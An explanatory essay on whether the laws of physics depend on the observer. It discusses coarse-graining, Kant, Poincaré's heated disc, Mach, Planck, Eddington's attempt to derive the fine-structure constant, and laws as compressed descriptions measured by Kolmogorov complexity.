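# Whether the laws of physics depend on the observer

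## What does it mean to say that the laws of physics depend on the observer?

A law of physics is a general statement, usually an equation, that holds across many physical systems and supports predictions about them. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, covers both a falling apple and the Moon's orbit. Physicists mostly speak of discovering such laws, as if the laws already existed and would be the same for anyone who looked for them. Some physicists and philosophers doubt this, and hold that laws are short descriptions of a world too detailed for anyone to describe in full, and that the describer's limits have shaped these descriptions. If they are right, a different kind of mind might describe the same world with different laws.

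An observer, in this debate, is any system, human or not, that takes in information about the world and describes it. A statement is observer-relative if its truth depends on facts about the observer, which here means the observer's senses, memory, computing power, language or purposes. "Lemons taste sour" is observer-relative because it depends on the kind of tongue doing the tasting, while "Lemons contain citric acid" is not. Observer-relative statements need not be arbitrary. Lemons do taste sour to people, and nobody can change that by deciding otherwise. The dispute is over whether, and in what respects, the laws of physics resemble the statement about taste.

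### A gas in a cylinder

Wolfram's *Observer Theory* uses the example of a gas in a cylinder, closed at one end by a movable piston, to explain what observers do.

One way to describe the gas is molecule by molecule. Each molecule needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum (its mass times its velocity). A mole of gas, which fills about 24 litres at room temperature, has roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules, so the full description takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers. A machine that recorded a billion numbers every second would need more than a hundred million years to list the values for a single instant. Physicists call this complete description the microstate.

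The other way uses only the pressure P, the volume V, the temperature T and the amount of gas n. For a thin gas, these are related by PV = nRT, where R is a constant. A description at this level is called a macrostate. Chen (2023) explains in *Laws of Physics* that a macrostate corresponds to a whole region of microstates that look alike on the large scale. Treating them all as one state is called coarse-graining. Chen adds that the region has no sharp edge. Someone has to choose how finely to divide the possibilities, and past a certain point any more precision in that choice looks arbitrary.

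The piston shows how coarse-graining can arise physically. The forces holding it together are much stronger than the tiny push from each molecule that hits it, so it moves as one rigid body and responds only to the total push. A huge number of molecular arrangements therefore produce the same movement. Wolfram bases his notion of an observer on this, as a part of the world in which many different outside states lead to the same inside state and some further processing happens inside.

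### The argument in four steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for observer-dependence runs:

1. The full state of the world exceeds what any limited mind can hold.
2. The laws of physics are compressed descriptions of that world.
3. Which compression is best depends on the describer's language, memory, computing power and purposes.
4. So a different kind of mind could have different laws.

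Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that no mind can record the full state of the world. A mind cannot record the state of every particle in even one mole of gas, and it is only a small part of the world it would have to record.

The physicist James Hartle states the second clearly in *Excess Baggage* (1991). He imagines a record of every particle's position and momentum in a system at a long series of times. A physicist can replace that record with a much shorter description, made up of the positions and momenta at one time plus the equations of motion. The same equations also shorten the records of many other systems, and Hartle thinks this wide reuse is what makes them laws.

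Hartle's equations of motion and the gas law compress information in different ways, though. The equations lose nothing in principle, at least in classical physics, because one exact microstate is enough to calculate the system's microstates at all other times. The law PV = nRT relates quantities that leave out the details of individual molecules. The argument looks most persuasive for the gas law, since the describer seems free to choose which details to leave out. But people who ask whether "the laws of physics" depend on us usually mean the equations of motion, and for those the third premise needs separate support.

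Hartle argues that equations are useless to someone who cannot read them, so a complete list of what replaces the raw data has to include methods of calculation, mathematics, a language, a culture and even a specific evolutionary history. Items later in this list look more specific to human beings. Which summary of the data is useful also depends on the observer's purpose. An engineer who worries that a boiler will burst wants the pressure, while a chemist studying how single molecules stick to a surface would find the pressure a poor summary.

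The piston counts a little against the third premise, because it has no language or purposes and still responds to the sum of the impacts. Some coarse-graining comes from the way large rigid objects interact with small ones, so any observer with large rigid instruments would get it automatically, whatever its mind was like.

### Two views of what a law is

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what a law is, and philosophers fall into two main camps on this question. In *Laws of Nature*, Hildebrand introduces both by picturing the world as a huge mosaic whose tiles are all the events that ever happen.

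On the summarising view, which philosophers call Humean after David Hume, the tiles could have fallen in any arrangement and nothing made them fall as they did. The mosaic happens to contain patterns, and a law describes the most significant ones. On the governing view, something constrains the arrangement, though its supporters disagree about what. Some posit special properties, some a god, and some, including Chen, hold that laws are basic facts about the world that nothing deeper explains. Hildebrand compares the governing view to a video game in which players explore a simulated world and try to work out its physics. The program produces the patterns on the screen, and the game ends when the players have found the laws written in it.

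The two camps can agree on every equation but differ over which is more basic, the laws or the behaviour they describe. The summarising camp holds that the gas law is true because of what gases do, while the governing camp holds that gases behave as they do because of laws, either the gas law itself or deeper laws behind it.

This makes the second premise ambiguous. It may mean that the equations in textbooks are compressed descriptions, which both camps can accept. It may also mean that a law is nothing more than the compressed description. The governing camp rejects this, since in its view the law is the reason the data could be compressed. On this view, the four steps establish only that other minds might write different equations in their textbooks. Chen makes the point that changing how people judge simplicity would not change which facts are the fundamental laws. The summarising camp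 cannot readily give this reply. If a law is the best summary, then someone must say what "best" means, and David Lewis, who gave the view its best-known form, hoped that one summary would be best by any reasonable standard.

### Four things the conclusion might mean

The claim that a different kind of mind could have different laws of physics can be very modest or extreme, and people who defend it do not always make clear which they mean. It helps to distinguish four readings.

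On the notation reading, other minds would write the same laws in another form. They might measure the gas on another temperature scale, or use mathematics that looks nothing like ours but yields identical predictions. This is almost certainly true, and human physicists already write the same laws in different forms. Hartle describes two ways of doing quantum mechanics. One follows a wave function through time using the Schrödinger equation. The other, due to Richard Feynman, assigns a number to every path a particle could take and adds the numbers up. For slowly moving particles the methods are equivalent, and one can derive the Schrödinger equation from Feynman's sum. But Hartle argues that they stop being equivalent once space and time themselves obey quantum rules, because only the wave-function method needs a preferred time. Two communities that began with equivalent notations could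 therefore end up looking for different theories.

The regularities reading makes a stronger claim, that other minds would pick out other patterns, or patterns at another scale. A being that could follow every molecule might never use temperature, and one the size of a molecule might never think of it. The laws these minds used would differ in content but would not conflict, since the being that followed every molecule could average over them and find that PV = nRT holds. So the governing camp can accept this reading too, as long as it is about which laws a mind uses. The reading still matters, because people have mistaken a pattern of this kind for a fundamental one. Hartle notes that nineteenth-century physicists took the increase of entropy (roughly, of molecular disorder) to be a strict and basic law. Their successors came to see it as an overwhelmingly probable outcome, and traced its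 appearance partly to the simple early state of the universe and partly to our inability to follow molecules.

On the rival-laws reading, other minds would arrive at different *fundamental* laws that fit the world equally well. Hartle sees little reason to be confident that groups of observers with different histories and different data would reach the same fundamental theory, even given unlimited time. More than one theory can fit finite data, just as many curves pass through a finite set of points. Hildebrand gives the example of Arthur Eddington's team, whose 1919 measurements of starlight near the eclipsed Sun favoured Einstein's theory. Defenders of Newton could still adjust their theory to match the measurements, though considerations such as simplicity counted against doing so.

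Those cases involve limited data, however, and more data can rule out one of the tied theories. The rival-laws reading needs ties that no observation could ever break. Hartle's best candidate concerns theories of how the universe began. Moving one gram of matter on Sirius by a centimetre, in an unknown direction, makes it impossible to calculate the past motions of a mole of gas for more than a few seconds. Building a theory also moves matter, so Hartle concludes that many theories of the initial state must be indistinguishable to the people who construct them. This argument applies to initial conditions and does not show that the equations of motion have similar rivals. Even a permanent tie would not settle the matter, because the governing camp would say that at most one of the tied theories is right and nobody can find out which, while for the summarising camp there may be no further fact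 to find.

The most extreme reading is the no-laws reading, on which there are no laws apart from minds. An online essay, *Physics has laws, the Universe might not*, conjectures that physical laws are reusable templates that people create inside themselves to make sense of the universe. Hartle's similar-sounding claim that the laws do not exist independently of the data makes them depend on there being data, but not obviously on what anyone thinks of it. He compares being lawful with being "random" or "computable", which are properties of a number, and no one's opinion makes a number computable.

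Anyone who defends the no-laws reading has to explain why the templates work. A template made with one cylinder in one laboratory correctly predicts the pressure in another laboratory. The natural explanation is that gases everywhere share a pattern. A defender can accept this and insist that the pattern becomes a law only when some mind formulates it, but then much of the disagreement with the weaker readings is about the word "law".

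### Claims that sound similar

*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) lists moving clocks, quantum measurements and temperature as cases where the result depends on the observer. This natural grouping can mislead, because several well-known ideas in physics involve observers without implying that laws depend on minds.

Relativity of motion is the most familiar kind of dependence on the observer. If the gas cylinder is on a moving train, a passenger and someone on the platform assign different velocities to every molecule, and in Einstein's theory they also disagree about lengths, durations and which events are simultaneous. But they use the same laws, as the theory requires. *Ruliology* (2023), part of Wolfram's programme, shows that relativity of motion is separate from the idea that the laws themselves depend on the observer. It traces many fundamental laws to our limits as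 observers and also holds that the laws are the same in every reference frame.

Some interpretations of quantum mechanics give observers a larger role. In relational quantum mechanics, which Carlo Rovelli introduced in 1996, a quantity such as a particle's position has a value only relative to another system with which the particle interacts. That system can be any physical system, including an inanimate object such as a piston. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* compares this to giving our speed as 11 kilometres per second relative to the Sun, which does not imply that the Sun has a mind.

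QBism comes closer to making the laws of physics depend on the observer. In *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, Fuchs and Stacey (2025) treat a quantum state as one agent's personal beliefs about what will happen to that agent. They treat the Born rule, which connects states with probabilities, as advice on keeping those beliefs consistent rather than as a law of nature. The beliefs vary between agents, but the advice is the same for every agent, and Fuchs and Stacey suggest that a world of a different character might call for different advice.

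Anthropic selection concerns where observers can exist. In *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, Azhar and Linnemann (2024) trace the idea to Brandon Carter, who pointed out in 1974 that we can expect to observe only conditions that allow for our presence, and they read it as a warning about selection effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, almost all hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe if the strong nuclear force were more than about 50 per cent stronger. It is therefore no surprise that nobody observes such a force. This reasoning compares possible worlds by whether they could contain observers, whereas the four-step argument holds the world fixed and varies the mind that describes it.

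## How much of physics did Kant, Mach, Poincaré and Eddington trace to the mind?

Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that the human mind supplies space and time. Over the next century and a half, three physicists asked what the mind contributes to other parts of physics. Henri Poincaré asked this about the choice of geometry, Ernst Mach about the laws, and Arthur Eddington about the constants of nature.

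### Space and time as human forms

Kant begins the *Critique of Pure Reason* by separating what people sense from how it is arranged. When someone sees a red patch to the left of a green one, or hears a bang after seeing a flash, the colours, the flash and the bang come through the senses. Kant argues that their arrangement cannot come that way, because anyone who notices that two things are side by side is already placing them in space. He adds that people can think of space with nothing in it but cannot picture there being no space. He concludes that space and time are forms of human perception, the order in which our minds arrange whatever affects them, and that things in themselves are not in space or time.

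Kant's main evidence is geometry. He took Euclid's theorems to be both certain and informative about the world. Measurement could show only that every triangle measured so far had satisfied them. He could not see how anyone could know in advance that the next triangle would satisfy them if space belonged to the things themselves. The certainty makes sense if the mind supplies the space in which triangles appear, because no triangle can appear to us outside that space.

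For Kant, space depends on the mind more deeply than the sourness of a lemon does. He warns against illustrating his view with tastes and colours, because the taste of a wine can differ from one drinker to the next, while space is the same for every human being. People could therefore never discover their own contribution to space by comparing their experiences.

Kant writes that our way of perceiving belongs to every human being but not necessarily to every being, and that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings share it. He allows that all finite minds may have to share it. The one exception he describes is God, who does not depend on objects affecting him and so does not perceive them in space or time.

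Kant treated causality separately, as a concept we think with rather than a form of perception. Someone looking over a house can see the roof or the door first, but someone watching a ship drift downstream has to see it upstream first. Kant argued that we can tell a real sequence of events from a mere sequence of glances only by assuming that the events follow a rule. He concluded that the mind supplies the principle that every event has a cause, but he thought we learn much of physics from experience, including the fact that the sun melts wax.

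In the 1820s János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky worked out a geometry in which many lines through a given point never meet a given line, where Euclid allows only one. This alone did not refute Kant, because he had already said that nobody can derive "two straight lines cannot enclose a space" from the concepts of *two* and *straight line*, which amounts to saying that logic permits the opposite. His view depended on the stronger claim that no geometry except Euclid's could ever fit what human beings perceive.

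### The heated disc

In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), Poincaré argued against that stronger claim. If space were a frame imposed on each individual perception, he wrote, nobody could imagine perceptions that fitted another geometry. He thought we learn geometry from the order in which perceptions follow one another. If a cup slides to the left, a person can recover the earlier view by moving their eyes, but if the cup breaks, no movement will bring that view back. People learn in this way to distinguish changes of place from changes of state, and geometry summarizes which movements undo which displacements. He thought that a creature that could not move would never form the idea of space, and that a mind exactly like ours would arrive at a different geometry if it grew up among bodies that moved differently.

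To show this he invented a world inside a heated sphere. Textbooks usually take a flat slice through the middle, which gives a disc. The disc has radius R, and the temperature at distance r from the centre is proportional to R² − r², so that it falls to absolute zero at the edge. Every material changes length in proportion to its absolute temperature, and takes on the local temperature at once. Gömöri, in *Facts and conventions on Poincaré's disc*, writes the two rules as

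T = T₀(R² − r²)/R² and L = L₀[1 + (T − T₀)/T₀],

where T₀ and L₀ are the temperature and the length of a ruler at the centre. Putting the first into the second gives L = L₀(1 − r²/R²). A ruler halfway out has three quarters of its central length.

Suppose the disc has a radius R of 100 metres, and a surveyor sets out from the centre with a ruler whose length there, L₀, is one metre. By the time she is a distance r from the centre, she has counted (R/L₀) × artanh(r/R) ruler-lengths. The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, grows without limit as r approaches R.

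| Distance from centre | Length of ruler there | Ruler-lengths counted from centre | Measured circumference ÷ measured diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.99 m | 10.0 | 3.16 |
| 50 m | 0.75 m | 54.9 | 3.81 |
| 90 m | 0.19 m | 147 | 10.1 |
| 99 m | 0.02 m | 265 | 59 |

Her steps shrink along with her ruler, so she never reaches the edge and concludes that her world is infinite. She also finds that circles have too large a circumference for their diameter, whereas on a flat surface every value in the last column would be 3.14. Her values are those that Bolyai and Lobachevsky's geometry gives for a surface of constant negative curvature, which is saddle-shaped around every point.

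She cannot discover her mistake by looking. In Poincaré's imagined world, light travels through a medium that slows it more and more towards the edge, with a refractive index proportional to 1/(R² − r²). Light rays therefore bend into arcs of circles, which look straight to her and are also the shortest paths when she measures them with her ruler.

Two explanations fit her measurements. Either space is curved, rulers keep their length and the temperature is the same everywhere, or space is flat and rulers shrink as they move into the cold. Gömöri writes each explanation as a geometry plus a physics, and both sums equal the same observed facts. Anyone who changes the geometry has to change the physics to match. Whether the world is finite and whether rulers shrink are then matters of convention. The table's first two columns are also conventional, because they belong only to the flat description.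 Both descriptions agree on the last two columns, on which bodies touch and on where each ray of light arrives.

Poincaré concluded that experience guides us to the most convenient geometry, not the truest. Convenience depends partly on upbringing. He imagined a world where objects change size with temperature, and thought its inhabitants would prefer to describe space as curved. If we moved there, he thought, we would keep Euclidean geometry and explain our measurements by the effects of heat.

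But the two descriptions fit the measurements equally well only because the cold shrinks all materials equally. If brass shrank more than wood, the surveyor could compare a brass ruler with a wooden one and find a mismatch that would be hard to explain with a uniform temperature. The flat description also includes a hot centre that nobody could locate. The measured geometry is the same around every point, so the inhabitants could put the centre anywhere and their calculations would still match their measurements. Anyone who thinks that only one description is true can reasonably count this against the flat one.

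Physicists brought up on Euclidean geometry later found it more convenient to give it up, which Poincaré had not expected. Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) treats gravity as the curvature of space and time together, and about half the bending of starlight that it predicts near the Sun comes from the curvature of space. Poincaré's broader point survives, because observations still test geometry and physical laws together, and a physicist can keep a flat background by adding a field that distorts all rulers and clocks alike.

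Kant's claim that Euclid's theorems necessarily apply to everything we can perceive has held up less well, because measurements of visible light now count against them. Relativity also removed the single order of time that he took for granted. People may still picture space as Euclidean, as a defender of Kant can argue, but this constrains physics little, because they have learned to calculate with other geometries and test the results. It remains plausible that any mind must arrange its perceptions in some way.

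### Laws that save memory

Mach looked for the mind's contribution in the laws themselves. In *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*, an 1882 lecture to the Vienna academy, he argues that a mind with limited powers has to economise. It could store what it knows about falling bodies as a table, with 4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two, 44.1 after three, and so on for every fraction of a second. Or it could remember that the distance is ½gt², with g equal to 9.81 metres per second per second, and calculate any entry when it needs one. Mach holds that a natural law is only a "concise, abridged description" of this kind. It contains less than the facts do, because it keeps only the side of them that matters to us.

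Mach takes the same view of mathematics. He says direct counting could solve every problem, though it might take a lifetime, so methods only save labour. Gori and Guzzardi, in *Ernst Mach*, quote an 1872 essay in which he says laws have only an "economical value" beyond the facts they sum up. It seems to follow that a mind that remembered every fact would not need laws.

Mach argues that causality, which Kant called a concept of the understanding, is a habit of applying familiar experience to new cases. Nature exists only once, he says, and no event recurs exactly, so "like causes have like effects" is true only of the simplified copies of events that we make in thought. He similarly treats time as a comparison between changes. When we say that a falling stone gains 9.81 metres per second every second, we mean that it gains that much speed while the Earth completes another 86,400th of a turn.

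Mach's account is weakest on prediction. A table of past falls has no entry for a stone dropped tomorrow, but the formula can be used to predict its fall correctly, so even a perfect memory of the past would not replace the formula. Mach accepts that science depends on a fairly stable environment, but that stability is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on how much anyone can remember. Gori and Guzzardi find that Mach treats theories as constructions that save effort but also need constant confirmation from facts. Scholars still disagree about how much of a realist that makes him.

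Mach regarded atoms as a tool for representing phenomena, like a mathematical function. From 1908 Jean Perrin estimated the number of molecules in a mole by several unrelated methods, including one based on the jiggling of tiny grains in water, and got roughly the same answer each time. If atoms were only a tool, there would be no reason to expect the methods to agree.

### Planck's objection

Max Planck argued at Leiden in December 1908, and again in New York the next year, that Mach had the direction of physics backwards. Planck (1915), in *Eight Lectures on Theoretical Physics*, agrees that physics began with the senses. Optics dealt with what people see, acoustics with what they hear, and the theory of heat with what they feel as warm. But physicists then removed the senses from their definitions, and they now define a colour by its wavelength and a temperature by the expansion of a substance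 or by the second law of thermodynamics. They have even moved radiant heat into optics, although people feel it as warmth and cannot see it.

For Planck the reward is a single physics for all places, times and cultures. He doubted that any inhabitants of Mars would have eyes and ears like ours, but he was sure they would know the law of gravitation and the conservation of energy if they were intelligent enough. *Max Planck at 150* (2008) describes how he had already combined his own constant with the speed of light and Newton's gravitational constant to get units of mass, length and time that he meant to hold even for "non-human civilisations". In modern notation the unit of length is √(ħG/c³), about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres.

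The history is good evidence that physics does not depend on particular senses, since a physicist born blind can use wavelengths as well as anyone. It is much weaker evidence about memory, computing power and purposes, because every physicist in that history had human ones. Planck's argument that Martians would share our physics has the same gap. He says that anyone who doubts this will be unable to explain why Americans and Germans have the same physics, but Americans and Germans have the same kind of brain. His units do not fill this gap either, since only a civilisation that had already found laws containing those three constants could construct them. In any case, Planck wanted to remove only the individuality of the particular physicist, and he added that "a physics without the physicist is unthinkable".

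Planck also charged that the economical view, though free of contradiction, had never helped physics to advance. He was probably wrong, because asking where entrenched concepts came from had proved useful to Einstein. In *Einstein's Obituary for Ernst Mach*, Einstein wrote that Hume and Mach had helped him a great deal, and that Mach had come close to demanding a general theory of relativity almost half a century earlier.

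### Eddington's net

Eddington traced much more of physics to the mind than the others did. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), he calls his position selective subjectivism and explains it with a story about an ichthyologist who casts a net and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. When an onlooker objects that the sea is full of smaller creatures which the net cannot hold, the ichthyologist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish". The catch stands for physical knowledge, and the net for the senses and intellect we use to get it.

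Anyone who had measured the mesh could have worked out the two-inch rule without going to sea, and it will hold for every future catch. But nothing about the net guarantees the rule about gills. Eddington boldly put all the fundamental laws of physics in the same class as the two-inch rule. Batten (2003), in *Readers Elaborate on Fashion and Truth, Fact and Theory*, recalls that Eddington even asked whether Ernest Rutherford had found the atomic nucleus or manufactured it.

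Some of Eddington's examples do not fit his story of the fishing net well. In *Sir Arthur Eddington's The philosophy of physical science*, the philosopher C. D. Broad discusses the phrase "simultaneity of two physical events in remote places", which sounded meaningful because it was grammatical. Einstein showed that the phrase has no meaning until someone specifies how to measure such simultaneity. He had exposed a confusion about what physicists were measuring, rather than a class of objects that their methods had missed, like the fish that slip through the net.

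Eddington's theory made one claim that an experiment could check, about the fine-structure constant, α, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. This constant is a pure number, so its value is the same in any system of units. If the mind's way of knowing fixed even this number, the case for observer-dependence would be very strong.

In 1929 Eddington argued, by counting the entries in an array, that 1/α had to be exactly 136. The theory of the electron uses arrays of four rows and four columns, which have 16 entries. For a pair of electrons he used an array of 16 rows and 16 columns, made symmetric so that the entries above the diagonal repeat those below it. That leaves 16 entries on the diagonal and 120 on one side of it, or 136 independent entries. Measurements, however, already pointed to a value near 137. Critics nicknamed him Sir Arthur Adding-One when he soon found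 a reason to count one more, connected with the fact that two electrons can't be told apart.

The corrected theory still disagrees with experiment. Physicists now measure 1/α as about 137.036, which differs from 137 by more than a million times the experimental uncertainty. The effective strength of the force also rises with the energy of a collision, which a count of entries in an array does not predict. It reaches about 1/128 at the energies where accelerators produce Z bosons (heavy particles that carry the weak nuclear force).

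Few physicists at the time checked Eddington's reasoning in detail. Broad (1940) complained that his expert colleagues always advised him to reject Eddington's conclusions because such things must be wrong somewhere, but did not find the error. They were right to reject the number. Eddington had claimed to know the value without measuring it, then revised his count from 136 to 137 when the measurements disagreed. A method that can produce either number does not support the idea that the mind determines α.

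Eddington's failure does not rule out a later theory that derives α from something deeper, nor does it refute his more modest point that instruments and senses select what reaches us. But we can detect what such a selection leaves out. In 1800 William Herschel spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism and placed a thermometer just beyond the red end, where he could see nothing. The thermometer warmed up, so he could read the effect of infrared light off the scale even though he could not see the light itself.

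## In what sense is a physical law a compressed description?

Mach called a natural law an abridged description of the facts, but he had no way to measure how much a law abridges them. Mathematicians developed a measure in the 1960s that lets us ask how much the length of the shortest description depends on the describer.

In Hartle's account, a few starting values and the equations of motion, or laws of dynamics, replace a long record of observations. He adds laws of initial conditions, which describe how the universe began, because nobody can measure where every particle in a large system started. Most of those values have to come from theory, which can supply them only statistically.

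Hartle doubts that the result is unique, partly because of his longer list, which runs from methods of calculation to culture and evolutionary history. He also doubts it because he thinks that when a theory predicts only probabilities, as quantum theory does, people could arrive at different theories whatever criteria they used to choose between them.

### A thrown ball

Suppose cameras record the position of a thrown ball at 1,000 evenly spaced instants and store each position as three 32-bit coordinates (a bit is a single 0 or 1). The record takes 1,000 × 3 × 32 = 96,000 bits.

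If the air has no effect and the cameras make no errors, the starting position and starting velocity determine the whole flight, and each takes three numbers to specify. The horizontal coordinates change at a steady rate, and the height after t seconds is z₀ + vt − ½gt², where z₀ is the starting height, v the starting upward speed and g the strength of gravity. The six numbers, g and the interval between instants take 256 bits. A program that calculates the 1,000 positions from them takes a few hundred more in a compact language. The whole description is under about 1,000 bits, roughly a hundredth of the record.

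Recording a thousand throws would take 96 million bits. The same program works for all of them, so each new throw adds only its own six numbers, or 192 bits. According to Hartle, such wide reuse makes an equation a law.

The division between the law and the particular facts can change. If every throw takes place on Earth, the program can include g as a constant. If some take place on the Moon, g must be stored with each throw, unless the program contains Newton's law of gravitation and calculates g from the mass and radius of the Earth or Moon. Hartle suspects that even the division between dynamics and initial conditions is a habit from laboratory work, where the experimenter chooses the initial conditions and the dynamics determine what follows. No experimenter chose the initial conditions of the universe, and he wonders whether a more general principle determines both those conditions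 and the dynamics.

Real cameras make errors, which also have to be stored. If a 32-bit coordinate covers a range of 100 metres, it can register differences as small as about 23 nanometres. If the cameras' errors are spread over a millimetre, the last 15 or so bits of each coordinate are effectively random, and no equation will predict them. Storing those bits takes about 46,000 bits in total, so the law shortens the record from 96,000 bits to about 47,000.

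Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use the standard formula L(M) + L(D|M) for the total length of a description. L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D|M) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data exactly. A model compresses the data if the total is less than the length of the raw record.

The formula also shows when a more complicated law is worth having. Suppose air resistance carries the ball up to a metre away from the ideal curve. Correcting each of the 1,000 recorded positions separately takes more than 10,000 bits, while a term for air resistance might add 200 bits to the program. With only five recorded positions, the term would save at most about 100 bits of corrections, fewer than it adds. The best description therefore depends on how much the observer has recorded, although the air slows the ball in both cases.

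### The shortest program

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Most people now call this length the string's Kolmogorov complexity. In symbols,

K(s) = min{|p| : U(p) = s},

where s is the string, |p| is the length of a program p in bits, and U is the programming language, or strictly the machine that runs the programs.

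Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of sending the first ten billion digits of π. Each digit appears about equally often, so a code based on frequencies barely shortens the message, which takes 40 billion bits at 4 bits per digit. But the sender can transmit an instruction to print the first ten billion digits of 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), which fits on one line.

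The definition mentions a programming language, and this seems to let the observer back in. Suppose people write their programs in Python and some other being uses a language that looks nothing like it. If Python can express every computation, someone can write an interpreter in Python, a program that reads the other being's programs and carries them out. Placing the interpreter in front of any of those programs turns it into a Python program. The shortest Python program for a string can therefore exceed the other being's shortest program by at most the length of the interpreter. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so

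|K₁(s) − K₂(s)| ≤ c for every string s,

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities in the two languages. The constant c depends on the languages and not on the string. This is the invariance theorem.

The theorem partly answers Hartle's worry about his longer list. Any algorithms, mathematics and linguistic rules a stranger needed to use our equations could go into an interpreter, which the stranger would need only once. If the interpreter took a million bits, it would far exceed the 95,000 bits saved on a single perfect throw. But a million such throws would save about 96 billion bits, roughly a hundred thousand times the length of the interpreter.

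Bédard extends the point from programming languages to any physical system. It is widely believed, but not proved, that an ordinary computer can carry out every computation that any physical process can. If so, no brain, whatever its design, could use a code that describes data more briefly than Python by more than a constant, and there would be a limit to how much two minds could disagree about how regular the world is.

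### What a change of language can still alter

The smaller the constant, the more the theorem limits observer-dependence in practice. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess that complexities measured in different reasonable languages would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be definite for practical purposes. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could single out one language without being arbitrary.

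Unreasonable languages can differ by far more. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large and matters most for short strings. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine that can run any program but is designed so that a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length. One could also design a language in which the single symbol 1 prints the entire record of the ball's flight.

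Attempts to rule out such languages have not succeeded. One could require the language to have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone then has to choose the reference machine. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looked for a natural way to average over all machines that would give the contrived ones little weight, but did not find one. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), specialists instead rely only on results that hold for any choice of machine.

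By that standard, it can be a fact for everyone that a long record is highly compressible, but not that one theory is 200 bits simpler than another. Poincaré's surveyor on the heated disc has two theories, curved space with rigid rulers and flat space with shrinking ones, and both predict all her measurements. L(D|M) is therefore the same for both, and only the lengths of the theories differ. A change of language could reverse which is shorter, and further measurements would not help her decide which is simpler. The invariance theorem therefore does not settle which of two equivalent theories is simpler, and this matters to anyone who defines laws by their simplicity.

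There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. To be sure that a description is as short as possible, one would have to know what every shorter program prints. But some of these programs never stop, and nobody can reliably tell them apart from programs that stop after a very long time (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2016). A search can still find shorter and shorter descriptions, as *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes.

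The invariance theorem compares the shortest possible descriptions, which both observers may have failed to find. Their actual laws are only the best they have found so far, and depend on how long and how cleverly they have searched and how much computing time they had. Two civilisations could have very different physics textbooks even if the shortest descriptions of their data were nearly the same length.

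### How rare regularity is

Counting shows that most strings are incompressible, whatever the language. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n − k bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

The perfect record of the ball shrinks by more than 95,000 bits. Fewer than one in 2⁹⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings of its length shrink that much, and 2⁹⁵⁰⁰⁰ has more than 28,000 digits. Even the noisy record shrinks by more than 48,000 bits, which happens to fewer than one in 2⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of its length.

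This argument relies only on counting programs, so it holds for any mind that writes its descriptions in bits. The choice of language affects which strings are compressible, but choosing a language to suit a record doesn't make the record regular. If someone designs a language in which 1 prints the record of the ball's flight, the language itself contains the record, so the record's length still has to be counted.

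The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a similar point in *Real Patterns* (1991) about pictures made of 900 black or white dots. A system with a name for every possible picture needs 2⁹⁰⁰ names, and the longest of them take as many bits as the pictures themselves, even though a single name like "F" seems much shorter than 900 bits.

A long record of falling bodies or orbiting planets is therefore compressible whether or not anyone has compressed it, because compressibility is a property of the record. The planets' recorded positions were just as compressible before Kepler found his laws. An observer still decides what to record. Switching from metres to feet changes the complexity very little, because a short program can convert the figures back. But recording only the pressure of a gas discards the positions of its molecules, and no program can recover them from the pressure.

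*Physics has laws, the Universe might not* conjectures that laws are only reusable models inside observers. It suggests testing this by taking a random sequence as a toy universe, treating part of it as the observer, and seeing whether something like laws can emerge from spurious patterns. A long random sequence contains orderly stretches, and a commenter adds that an infinite one contains every finite sequence. An observer in an orderly stretch could form a model that fitted everything so far. But each new bit would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the model would have less than one chance in a million of predicting the next 20 bits correctly. Human models of falling bodies have kept working for centuries, so they cannot plausibly be spurious patterns of this kind.

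Another commenter objects that any universe we can specify already has a short description, such as "all strings of length n, with equal probability", which serves as its laws. A more convincing reply in the same discussion is that someone living inside a random universe would still find no laws there. A short description of the probability distribution is not a short description of the particular string that person observes.

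Someone who accepts that the regularities exist but uses the word "law" only for the models has to take the regularities as given. Compression only measures how much regularity there is and does not explain it.

### Several patterns in the same data

Even where a regularity exists, Dennett thinks there may be no single right way to describe it. In his example, a computer prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, so that five black bars appear. It then adds noise by changing some of the dots. One can send the picture by giving the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. If the noise has changed a quarter of the dots, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so this method saves at most 170 of the 900 bits needed to send every dot individually. If the noise has changed half of the dots at random, the method saves nothing.

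Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People see the bars in his 900-bit image at once because their eyes are good at detecting edges. If someone rewrote the same bits as a row of letters and digits, most people would see no pattern. Creatures with other senses or interests might also notice patterns that we miss.

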